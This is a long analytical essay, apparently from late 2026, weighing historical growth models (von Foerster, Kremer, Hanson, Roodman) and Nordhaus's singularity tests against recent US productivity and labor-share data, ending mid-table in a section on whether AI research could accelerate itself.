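Until about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence, so world output grew mainly because the population did. Since then, output per person has grown too. World output may have taken thousands of years to double at first, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

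### The curve that ended on November 13, 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published an equation for world population in the journal *Science*. They fitted it to 24 estimates from the time of Christ to 1958, as Willms recounts in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The result was:

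population = 179 billion / (years left)<sup>0.99</sup>

The "years left" are counted to an estimated date of 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. Von Foerster and colleagues turned this into Friday, November 13, 2026, and Kremer presumes they were joking. On this curve the growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to population, and population doubles each time half the remaining time passes. This is a Type II explosion, with the same shape as the third economy in the table of growth paths near the start of the report.

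For more than three decades, world population was higher than the curve predicted. Umpleby's 1987 piece in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found population still ahead in 1994. Population later fell behind the curve, which passed 8 billion in about 2004, while the world took until 2022 to get there. In October 2026, Li, Gao and colleagues noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that doomsday was a month away and that world population remained finite. That date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive.

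Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, eight years after the article appeared, and has since fallen by half, mainly because people chose to have fewer children, not because they ran out of food or space. The equation had matched two thousand years of data, but it stopped fitting almost as soon as people's behavior changed.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer supplied an economic reason for the curve, using two assumptions. The first is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the invention. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. The second comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. When better technology raises incomes above subsistence, people have more surviving children, until the larger population has brought incomes back down. In symbols, with *A* for technology, *P*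 for population and *g* for each person's inventiveness:

growth rate of *A* = *g* × *P*

growth rate of *P* is proportional to the growth rate of *A*

Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself. More people have more ideas, and more ideas feed more people.

Kremer tested whether population grew faster when it was larger, using 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. In the best fit, the population growth rate, in percent per year, was 0.524 times the population in billions. That gives 0.5% at one billion people and 1.6% at three billion, compared with an actual rate of 2.0% in the 1960s. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, this relationship would not have appeared.

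A second test used regions that lost contact with each other around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between them. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by 1500. As predicted, the Old World came first, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then by mainland Australia. Tasmania had no boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On small Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

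The chance of getting the four surviving regions in the right order by luck is 1 in 24. The correct order is suggestive but not strong evidence for the model, since the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model fits the sizes of the gaps between regions less well. When Kremer set it to match population density in the Old World, it predicted less than a sixth of the estimated density in the Americas.

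### Separate jumps or one smooth curve?

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. The data were 54 estimates of world output since two million BC, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. In Hanson's preferred version, output combines three exponentials:

- Hunting, with a doubling time of 224,000 years.
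- Farming, which took over around 4900 BC, with a doubling time of 909 years.
- Industry, with an eventual doubling time of 6.3 years.

The economy grew about 250 times faster in the farming era than in the hunting era, and about 140 times faster again in the industrial era. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, output would double every one to three weeks. A later version of Hanson's paper puts the doubling time in days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects such a transition within about a century and thinks it would take at most five years.

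The forecast extrapolates from two jumps, and the second has not followed the model. Hanson put the economy midway through a slow transition to industry's full speed, with the new mode overtaking the old in about 2020. Growth should therefore have been climbing towards 11% a year, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000, an average of about 3.7% a year. Hanson also tested what the method would have forecast in 1900. A simpler version with four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but the preferred version predicted only 22-fold.

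Roodman returned to the smooth curve with better statistics. The data are estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, and the equation is:

growth rate of output = *s* × *Y*<sup>*B*</sup> + *δ* + random shocks

Here *Y* is world output, *s* and *δ* are constants, and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If *B* is positive, growth tends to accelerate and can reach infinity in finite time. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, whose effects carry over into later growth. In some simulated histories the economy takes off by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000.

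Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. When the model starts from output in 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an account for general readers, gives a 95% range of 16 years on either side. That range covers uncertainty about the numbers in the equation, but not about whether it is the right equation.

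Roodman interprets the result as a sign that growth is unstable and could speed up greatly or collapse, and does not expect output to become infinite. In one of Roodman's simulations, output explodes, but it falls to zero instead when the model includes natural resources that economic activity uses up.

### Why did the pattern break?

In this loop, people produced ideas, ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. But higher output no longer leads people to have more children. Since the 1950s, the average number of births per woman worldwide has halved, from about 5 to 2.5, although output per person has risen greatly. Economists have several explanations, including that parents give up more income to spend time on children when wages are higher, and that parents who expect their children to need an education tend to have fewer of them and spend more on each.

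In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes rise gradually as progress speeds up. Once incomes are high enough, further increases reduce the number of children people have, and population growth slows.

Without the third link, more output no longer brings more researchers. New ideas also get harder to find, so steady progress requires a growing research workforce. Tom Davidson points out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that growth models in which ideas get harder to find can explain both the long acceleration and the steady US trend that followed. They produce acceleration while higher output leads to a larger population, and they give no reason to expect it after about 1880.

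AI could restore the link between output and the number of researchers. If machines could do research, more output would again mean more researchers, because machines can be built with money and materials, without the years it takes to raise a person. Erdil and Besiroglu base their main argument for explosive growth on this. They estimate that computing hardware equivalent to a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software used that hardware as efficiently as a brain does, and each system were as productive as an average US worker, saving a fifth of output would be enough for growth of 30% a year. This estimate excludes the extra ideas that AI researchers would produce.

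Li and colleagues observe that the 1960 type of equation has returned as a hypothesis about software, with AI systems doing research in place of people. History offers some evidence that growth accelerates when output can produce more inventors, but none that machines can be those inventors. If people still had to do some essential part of research or production, the feedback loop would remain incomplete.

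### How far can the ancient figures be trusted?

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so Roodman had to estimate it. For the years up to 10,000 BC, he multiplied population estimates by an assumed subsistence income of $400 per person a year, in 1990 dollars. For AD 1, 1000 and 1500, he used the economic historian Angus Maddison's income estimates, and he filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption can get the direction of change wrong. European incomes probably rose after the Black Death, because each survivor had more land, but in Roodman's series average world income falls between 1300 and 1400.

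The population figures are rough too. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all rely on the same estimates, many of them compiled by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who implied that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." Roodman uses a margin of error of 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1 and 25% for 1700.

Simple errors in the levels of the ancient figures matter less than some other choices about the data. When Roodman raised or lowered those figures within these margins, the median date for infinite output stayed between 2043 and 2050. Including the years before 10,000 BC and using annual data after 1950 moves it to 2060. Kremer also argues that McEvedy and Jones would, if anything, have hidden a smooth acceleration, because they thought population rose after great inventions and then leveled off.

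Acceleration before industrialization is harder to show. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC, but by less than 0.1% a year in every period from AD 1 to 1000. Kremer reports that the relationship between population and its growth rate was statistically significant well before 1800, but that it lost significance at times of war and plague in some versions of the test. Statistical tests for a break at the Industrial Revolution also give different results. Kremer found no break using all the data, but it is possible to find one if the data after 1960 are left out.

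Roodman's model also fits the industrial era poorly. When it is fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also higher than the model predicts from earlier data, and since 1990 it has been lower. If the model were right, its errors would not fall in the same direction several times in a row.

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a review by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, set off a long discussion of these problems. Garfinkel doubts that one equation with a few fixed numbers can describe ten thousand years of very different economies. If growth did not follow a smooth curve, he thinks it was most likely irregular within each era, with a rough upper limit on its speed. Roodman replied that growth may well have come in bursts, and cited radiocarbon evidence from the review that farming brought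 separate accelerations in different regions.

Neither a series of exponentials nor a single smooth curve is clearly the better description of past growth. By Hanson's measure, the average error is 1.7% for three exponentials and 10% for a smooth curve. But Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers and the smooth curve has at most three, so a closer fit is expected. The smooth curve also follows from a simple theory, and Roodman knows of no equally simple theory that produces jumps from one exponential to the next.

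One participant in the discussion suggested that growth could jump without any sudden invention if a small group or sector grew much faster than everything else. The total would barely change until that group or sector became large. If an automated sector made up 10% of the economy and grew by 50% a year, it would add 5 percentage points to total growth, and a year or two later it would add far more.

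Whether past growth followed a smooth curve or came in jumps matters less for the future than the dispute suggests. If it followed a smooth curve, growth has been below that curve for decades, and anyone who expects it to return has to explain why. Another jump is possible if growth has come in jumps, but two past jumps provide little evidence about when the next would happen.

The long-run evidence for acceleration is weaker still for living standards. In Maddison's estimates, average world income was $467 in AD 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. Output per person, the measure in the Dallas Fed chart, has therefore had only one great acceleration. Roodman also fitted the model to output per person for the world and for France, a stand-in for the most advanced economies. The model failed badly, with the typical simulated path reaching infinity before 6600 BC.

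### What can 150 steady years show?

The US data are much better but cover a short time. Suppose great accelerations happen at random, about twice in 12,000 years, as they did with farming and industry. A 150-year period would then have a 98% chance of containing none, so we would expect to see steady growth over that period whether or not another acceleration eventually comes.

The same rate gives a chance of less than 2% for the next hundred years, which is little support for expecting an acceleration soon. The estimate changes if accelerations depend on how much the economy has grown instead of how many years have passed. Hanson's farming era ended after output had grown roughly 200-fold, and output has already grown by more than that in the industrial era. On this basis, the next acceleration should have come in 1976 or 1996. It didn't happen in either year, but there are too few cases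 to tell which way of counting is right.

US growth has also stayed steady while the factors behind it changed. Since the 1930s, the country has had to raise its research effort more than 20-fold while productivity growth slowed. Population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Roodman notes that standard growth models produce constant growth only because economists assume that technology or population grows at a constant rate. Steady growth that depends on several changes offsetting each other could end if one of them stopped.

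The record is still strong evidence against the common argument that AI will accelerate growth because it is a very important technology. Electricity was also very important, and US growth stayed stable as it spread. A forecast of accelerating growth has to rest on something that earlier technologies could not do, such as replacing researchers or nearly all workers. Jones accepts that US growth has been stable for 150 years but considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would raise growth.

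History also contains no example of growth as fast as the explosive scenarios require. The Industrial Revolution was the fastest of the past accelerations, yet world population growth took about three centuries to rise from 0.2% to 2% a year. Rinehart quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who calculates that a decade of 20% annual growth would bring about 90 years' worth of progress. Clancy doubts that growth models are reliable so far outside the conditions economists built them to explain. His doubt applies equally to Roodman's curve, Hanson's jumps and any model that rules out explosive growth.

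## Do economic statistics show an acceleration coming?

In Nordhaus's model, machines keep improving and firms can easily use them in place of workers. As growth accelerates toward a singularity, income shifts toward the owners of capital, capital grows faster than output, and computers and software make up a growing share of that capital. Statistical agencies already track most of these quantities. Nordhaus used them to build six tests of whether the United States is approaching a singularity, which for this purpose begins when growth passes 20% a year.

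Of Nordhaus's six tests for an approaching singularity, two were weakly positive, three were negative and one was ambiguous. Extrapolating the positive ones put 20% growth about a century away. The version published in 2021 has the same six tests and tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near. The detailed figures below come from the January 2017 revision, in which most of the data end between 2012 and 2015.

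The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates three of the six tests every month in *Tracking the economic singularity*, which also adds new indicators, for a total of 12.

| What should rise as a singularity approaches | Nordhaus's result | Stanford Digital Economy Lab's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of replacing labor with capital | Ambiguous | Left out (hard to measure) |
| Productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
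| Capital share | Positive, about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital relative to output | Negative | Left out (could go either way) |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Positive, over 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Negative | Left out (hard to measure) |

Of the 12 indicators the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks, it rates two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and it sees no decisive evidence. The lab simulates how each indicator would have varied after 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 level, and rates the evidence as strong when the latest yearly average is at or above the 95th percentile of those simulations. A share that was already rising before 2010 can earn that rating by continuing to rise at the same speed. The capital share did this, so its rating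 doesn't show that growth in the share has sped up. Philip Trammell, who works on the project, wrote in an earlier version of the lab's page that macroeconomic data contained little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

### Can capital replace labor easily enough?

Growth explodes in Nordhaus's model only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one. To estimate it, Nordhaus compared capital's and labor's shares of income with the amount of capital per worker in US nonfarm business from 1948 to 2014. If capital's share of income rises as capital becomes more plentiful, that suggests an elasticity above one. He estimated the elasticity at 1.08 for the whole period, 0.93 before 1965 and 1.19 afterwards.

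But capital's share can also rise because technical progress changes the balance between machines and workers, even if substitution is hard. When Nordhaus allowed for a steady change of that kind, the estimates fell to 0.66 for the whole period and 0.83 after 1965. Whether the estimates fall above or below the threshold therefore depends on an assumption that can't be tested with these data. Other economists' estimates also fall on both sides, from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25 in a study of many countries.

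Nordhaus looked at whether each type of information capital's share of the total capital stock rose or fell as its price dropped. Software had an elasticity of 1.25 between 2000 and 2015, so its share grew as its price fell, while computers had an elasticity of only 0.60, so their share shrank.

Official releases don't report elasticities, so this test is not easy to update. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the economist John Quiggin notes that the elasticity of demand for computation has been close enough to one for decades to keep information technology's share of the economy roughly constant. AI is now making some kinds of computation much cheaper, and Quiggin asks whether demand will grow fast enough to give the companies building data centers the revenue they expect. In late November 2026 he leaned slightly toward the view that AI would transform a few fields, such as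 coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, but he added that no one can tell for sure.

### Is productivity growth rising?

A singularity requires faster productivity growth, but faster growth can have many other causes, so productivity data are better at ruling out a singularity under way than at confirming one. Nordhaus traced growth in total factor productivity by decade from 1890 to 2014. Growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and slowed greatly after 1970. It averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014.

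Output per hour rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. That is how much it would grow in a year if every quarter matched this one, so the actual increase in the quarter was about 1.2%.

Since late 2019, productivity, measured as output per hour, has grown by 2.3% a year, clearly faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. Output per hour is now about 5% higher than it would have been at the slower rate. But this is a recovery from a slump to the postwar norm, since growth has averaged 2.2% a year since 1947.

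Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives a longer comparison:

| | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Hours worked | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Output per hour | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| TFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Capital | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
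| Output per unit of capital | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

*Growth in US private nonfarm business, in percent per year.*

TFP growth since 2019 has averaged 1.0% a year, the same rate Nordhaus found for 2000 to 2014, and it slowed to 0.8% in 2025. Output per hour rose 2.2% that year. TFP contributed 0.8 points of that rise, more capital per hour of work contributed 0.9, and changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce contributed 0.4.

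Productivity has grown much more slowly in manufacturing than in the rest of the economy. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, manufacturing output per hour has grown by only 0.3% a year since late 2019 and fell slightly over the past year. This matters because a growth explosion driven by machines that build machines would have to involve manufacturing.

The official figure that best supports an acceleration is for corporations outside finance, where output per hour rose 5.0% over the past year. This estimate is preliminary and covers only part of the business sector, and the broader figure of 2.4% already includes these companies. If their output per hour keeps growing at that pace for several years, the broader figure will have to rise too.

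If a singularity like the one in Nordhaus's simulation were approaching, wage growth should also speed up. But Nordhaus found that real wage growth in private business fell from 2.6% a year in the 1990s to 1.5% between 2000 and 2013. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly compensation rose by 0.7%. Slow wage growth counts only against Nordhaus's version of the singularity, because a model in which machines replace workers perfectly would not predict rising pay.

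### Is more income going to capital?

As machines take over production, their owners should receive a growing share of income, up to nearly all of it. Nordhaus counted all income except workers' compensation as capital income, including depreciation, interest and mineral royalties, so his capital share is well above the one third in many textbook examples. Between 1948 and 2015, the share changed little at first, then rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and nearly half a point a year after 2000.

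Nordhaus counted the rise in capital's share of income as a positive result but did not think anyone understood its cause. Some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement problems, neither of which involves machines replacing people.

Labor's share of national income has been drifting down since about 1980, and the decline has continued. In the third quarter of 2026, labor received 52.7% of nonfarm business output, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. That leaves 47.3% for capital. The decline began long before AI agents existed, so a falling labor share can't be the "surefire marker" of their adoption that Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls it.

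The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has a more specific indicator, which measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to owners of capital and how much to workers, across the whole supply chain. If machines could make more machines without human help, capital would receive the entire dollar. Capital's share has been flat or slightly falling, which suggests that something other than self-reproducing machinery caused the record low in the national labor share.

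### How far away is the 80% mark?

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time the capital share reaches 80%. With the share rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, Nordhaus expected it to reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The share is now 47.3%, and at the same rate it would reach 80% in another 70 years, in 2096, so a decade of new data has barely changed the forecast.

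The calculation applies a trend for the whole economy to a starting point for nonfarm business. The labor share in nonfarm business alone fell by 0.42 points a year, and using that trend would add eight years to the estimate. Recent data suggest a shorter time. Over the past year, output per hour rose by 2.4% and real hourly compensation by 0.7%. If the prices firms charge rose as fast as consumer prices, the labor share fell by about 0.9 points, roughly twice the earlier pace.

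| Speed at which the capital share rises | Years until it reaches 80% |
|---|---|
| 0.42 points a year | 78 |
| 0.47 points a year | 70 |
| 0.9 points a year | 36 |
| 0.47 points a year at first, doubling every ten years | 25 |

The forecast's main weakness is that it assumes the capital share will keep rising at a constant speed, while a singularity is a self-reinforcing process. The last row illustrates this with an invented example. After five years, the capital share would have risen by 2.4 points on the steady path and 2.8 points on the accelerating one. The labor share can easily move by 0.4 points for unrelated reasons, so nobody could yet tell which path the economy was on, even though the capital share would reach 80% within a generation on the accelerating path and take most of a lifetime to do so on the steady one.

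The 80% mark is also specific to one simulation. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15% in 2030 with a capital share of only 55%. Most of the shift of income from labor to capital happens within a few years, so the statistics would change sharply, but only shortly before growth took off.

One participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on an online effective altruism forum, objected that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very particular model of technological change. The participant accepted the tests as evidence against a singularity soon but still put a meaningful probability on one. That seems fair. The tests show that the US economy had not come close to a singularity by the mid-2010s, and the newer figures extend that conclusion to 2026. Both are much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because a technology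 not yet in wide use has produced no trend to extrapolate.

### Is the economy building up information capital?

The ratio of private capital to business output fell by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, by 1.2% a year in the 1990s and by 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012, whereas Nordhaus expected it to rise faster and faster, provided that statisticians count better machines as more machines. The stock of software grew much faster than output in all three periods, but it was too small to affect the total.

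The official productivity data give a somewhat different result. In the table above, output per unit of capital fell by 0.7% a year between 1990 and 2007, so capital rose relative to output by about that much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics weights each asset by what it would cost to rent for a year. This gives more weight to computers, which lose value quickly, than to buildings. The figures also exclude owner-occupied homes. By this measure the test was weakly positive in the 1990s, but it is not positive now because capital and output have grown at almost the same rate since 2019.

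This test probably couldn't identify a singularity anyway. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out that under full automation, each unit of capital would probably produce more and more, so the ratio of capital to output would eventually fall. The ratio might rise first, if companies built large numbers of machines before those machines could raise output much. Since a singularity could involve both a rise and a fall, neither is good evidence for or against one.

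The makeup of the capital stock is more informative, because nearly all capital should be information capital near a singularity. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, together made up 4.6% of private fixed assets in 1960, 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012. Most of the increase came before 1990, and equipment's share fell afterwards, though Nordhaus counted the overall rise as a positive sign. Even at the average growth rate for the whole period, the combined share would take almost 140 more years to reach 80%.

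Intellectual property has remained the main source of growth in capital. The capital input of private nonfarm business grew 2.7 percent in 2024, and intellectual property accounted for 1.6 percentage points of that growth, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Software contributed about 0.8 points. Research and development, much of which has little to do with computing, contributed another 0.7. Information-processing equipment contributed 0.3 points, down from 0.5 in 2022, which is surprising during an AI boom.

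Those detailed figures stop before the largest spending on data centers. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 are about twice as high. The effect has begun to show in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker. After a decline, information-processing equipment's share of all business equipment has so far climbed back to its early-2000s level.

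Investment also reflects what companies expect from AI, which may differ from what they get. Wachter and Wachter warn that these companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. If the profits don't appear, this test will have turned more positive because of the companies' mistaken expectations.

### Could the statistics be missing the gains?

In 2015 Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that statisticians had no good way to measure. Nordhaus found a way to check this claim, because hidden progress in information technology should show up as rapid TFP growth in the industries that use it. If an airline buys computers that are far better than official figures recognize, it can run more flights with what look like the same inputs, so its measured TFP jumps.

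Detailed industry data from 1987 to 2014 shows no such pattern. TFP in computers and electronics grew by 7.6% a year, but air transportation came second with only 2.7%, and most other industries were far lower. Some industries sped up after 2000 and others slowed down, with no clear connection to how much information technology they used.

The check works only for technology that businesses buy. Nordhaus calculated that consumers bought 23% of information technology in 2002, worth about 2.5% of GDP. If official figures understated productivity growth in those products by as much as 10 percentage points a year, the figure for the whole economy would be 0.25 points too low. (The 2017 revision gives 0.025, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) An error of 0.25 points would equal a quarter of TFP growth in the period, which is too large to ignore but far too small to hide a singularity.

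Manufacturing, where output is relatively easy to measure, still shows little sign of hidden gains. TFP fell in 70 of 86 manufacturing industries in 2023, after falling in 65 in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But these data are too old to capture much use of generative AI.

The Nobel laureate economist Michael Spence has revived the measurement argument for AI. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reports Spence's view that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics. People could benefit from AI in ways that GDP doesn't count, but those benefits would not support the red line in the Dallas Fed's chart, which shows a path for measured GDP per capita.

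### What else moves these numbers?

The pandemic disrupted productivity data for years. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, TFP rose by 3.9% in 2021, fell by 1.1% in 2022, and grew by 1.6%, 1.5% and 0.8% in the next three years. Recessions and recoveries have similar effects, because companies adjust their workforce more slowly than their output. A firm that keeps idle workers through a slump can later produce more without hiring, so its output per hour rises even if its technology is unchanged.

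Slow growth in hours has been important recently. Employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026, Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters, while GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. Such a gap is fairly common, though it may look like machines replacing workers. Output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from The Economist.

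Building data centers adds to GDP whether or not anyone finds a good use for them. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist cited in The Nightly, estimated that spending on data centers and related capital accounted for about 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Such an estimate overstates the effect if it ignores imports, because chips and servers made abroad don't count toward US output. Still, construction can raise growth for several years and then reduce it when the building stops, whereas a productivity gain from using AI would last.

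Revisions can change estimates of productivity growth substantially within weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6% to 4.9%, mainly because output had grown faster than it first estimated. Earlier revisions lowered the estimates for the last quarter of 2025, from 2.8% to 1.8% (Ferreira, 2026, *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025*), and the first quarter of 2026, from 0.8% to 0.3% (Quartz, 2026).

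A similar surge occurred a year earlier. The Productivity Institute reported a first estimate of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025, and by March 2026 Ferreira gave the figure as 5.2%. The bureau now describes the latest 4.9% as the highest since 2020, so it must since have revised the 2025 figure below that. Anyone who took the 2025 surge as the start of an acceleration would have seen revisions remove part of it and growth fall to almost zero two quarters later.

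Market power can raise the capital share without any automation. Suppose a company sells $100 of goods and pays $60 in wages. If it raises prices by 10% without losing customers, sales rise to $110 and the labor share falls from 60% to about 55%. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7% over the past year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so higher margins may well explain part of the fall in the labor share. Output per hour at these companies also rose, which higher prices can't explain.

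### How much of recent productivity growth came from AI?

Productivity growth has risen from 1.5% a year before the pandemic to 2.3% since. Even if AI caused the whole increase, it would be adding 0.8 percentage points, which is well within the range of forecasts for a modest AI boost. Its real contribution must be smaller, since productivity growth had several years to recover before many companies used generative AI.

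Some economists think AI is already contributing substantially to productivity growth. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs a Stanford lab, saw a productivity revival and regarded it as a sign of AI's power. It also quoted Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics, who inferred that AI was making a large contribution from the fact that information and communication companies' output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while their employment fell. The same pattern would also appear if these companies were still reversing excessive pandemic hiring while demand for their services boomed.

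The most detailed attempt to separate these explanations casts doubt on a productivity boom. In July 2026, Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, examined the rise in productivity growth from about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that output grew at about the same pace in both periods, while growth in labor input slowed by 1.3 percentage points a year. In the technology boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose from a norm of 3% a year to about 5%.

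Luck then compared industries using six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude. If AI were raising productivity, the more exposed industries should have gained more. None of the measures predicted which industries cut back on labor after 2022 or where productivity growth sped up through 2024. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept during 2020 and 2021 did predict the later cutbacks, even after allowing for exposure to AI. If companies were mostly shedding surplus workers, the productivity gains will end once those workers are gone.

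The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimates total factor productivity (TFP) after removing the effect of using existing workers and equipment more intensively. CSIS reports that this measure grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. Such adjustments are uncertain, but a figure this low would be hard to reconcile with a technology boom that had already spread through the economy.

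The comparison of industries is good evidence against large effects of AI by 2024. It can't rule out gains in individual companies, and it is weak evidence about AI agents, which have become far more capable since then. Data for the third quarter of 2026 also fit Luck's explanation less well than the earlier data did. Hours worked did not fall, so the whole productivity gain came from higher output, as in the boom of the late 1990s. But over the full year, output grew by only 2.6%, about half the pace of that boom.

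## Is AI research already speeding itself up?

A self-reinforcing acceleration would be slow to show up in national statistics. One of the feedback loops in Davidson and colleagues' four-sector model runs through AI software, and research on the most advanced software takes place inside a few companies. Those companies employ thousands of researchers, while the United States has more than 150 million workers. Even if AI made each of those researchers ten times as productive tomorrow, GDP would hardly move until better models reached customers and those customers changed how they worked.

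Evidence of feedback should therefore appear first inside AI laboratories. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give another reason to look there. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction. (Chan's co-authors include people at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know these laboratories well but also have a stake in the subject.)

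Once AI does all software research, progress can keep accelerating without more computing power only if *r*, the returns to software research, is above one.

### Estimates of *r*

Chan and colleagues take their figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in software with growth in research labor in three subfields of AI research. For progress, they used existing estimates of how much less computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. For labor, they counted the different people who had published papers in each subfield.

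The central estimates of *r* for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The ranges with a 90% probability of containing the true value are much wider: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two ranges extend below 1, so the data for those subfields are compatible with progress that fades.

Averaged over the subfields, the central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, a 31% increase, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

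Li and colleagues calculate that the same equation reaches infinity after 19 months. In month 17, efficiency would be doubling about every two weeks, although a single training run can take three months or more. The calculation therefore shows what an *r* of 1.39 would mean if nothing else limited progress, which is also how Chan and colleagues present it.

The estimated λ of 1.40 is odd, since growth theory normally puts λ at one or less. It means that twice as many researchers make discoveries 2.6 times as fast. The estimate probably includes the effect of something else that grew alongside the number of researchers, most obviously computing power. With a λ of 1 and the same β, *r* would be 0.99, although a corrected estimate would probably change β too.

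Other errors could bias estimates of *r* in either direction. If neighboring fields contributed to progress and their workforce grew faster, counting authors in only one subfield understates labor growth and overestimates *r*. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, which leads them to underestimate *r*.

### Better algorithms or more computing power?

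Algorithms have improved for years while computing power has grown, so it is hard to say how much progress each would have produced alone. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains when a company trains with a lot of computing power than when it trains with little. A study that credits the whole gain to the algorithm would overstate how much progress better algorithms can bring once computing power stops growing.

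Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and computing power. Better algorithms then help only until their quality matches the available computing power. More hopefully, they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies kept scaling up, and that researchers would look for different ones if computing power were fixed.

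Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have improved, and the answer greatly affects *r*. When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples every year and list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
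|---|---|---|
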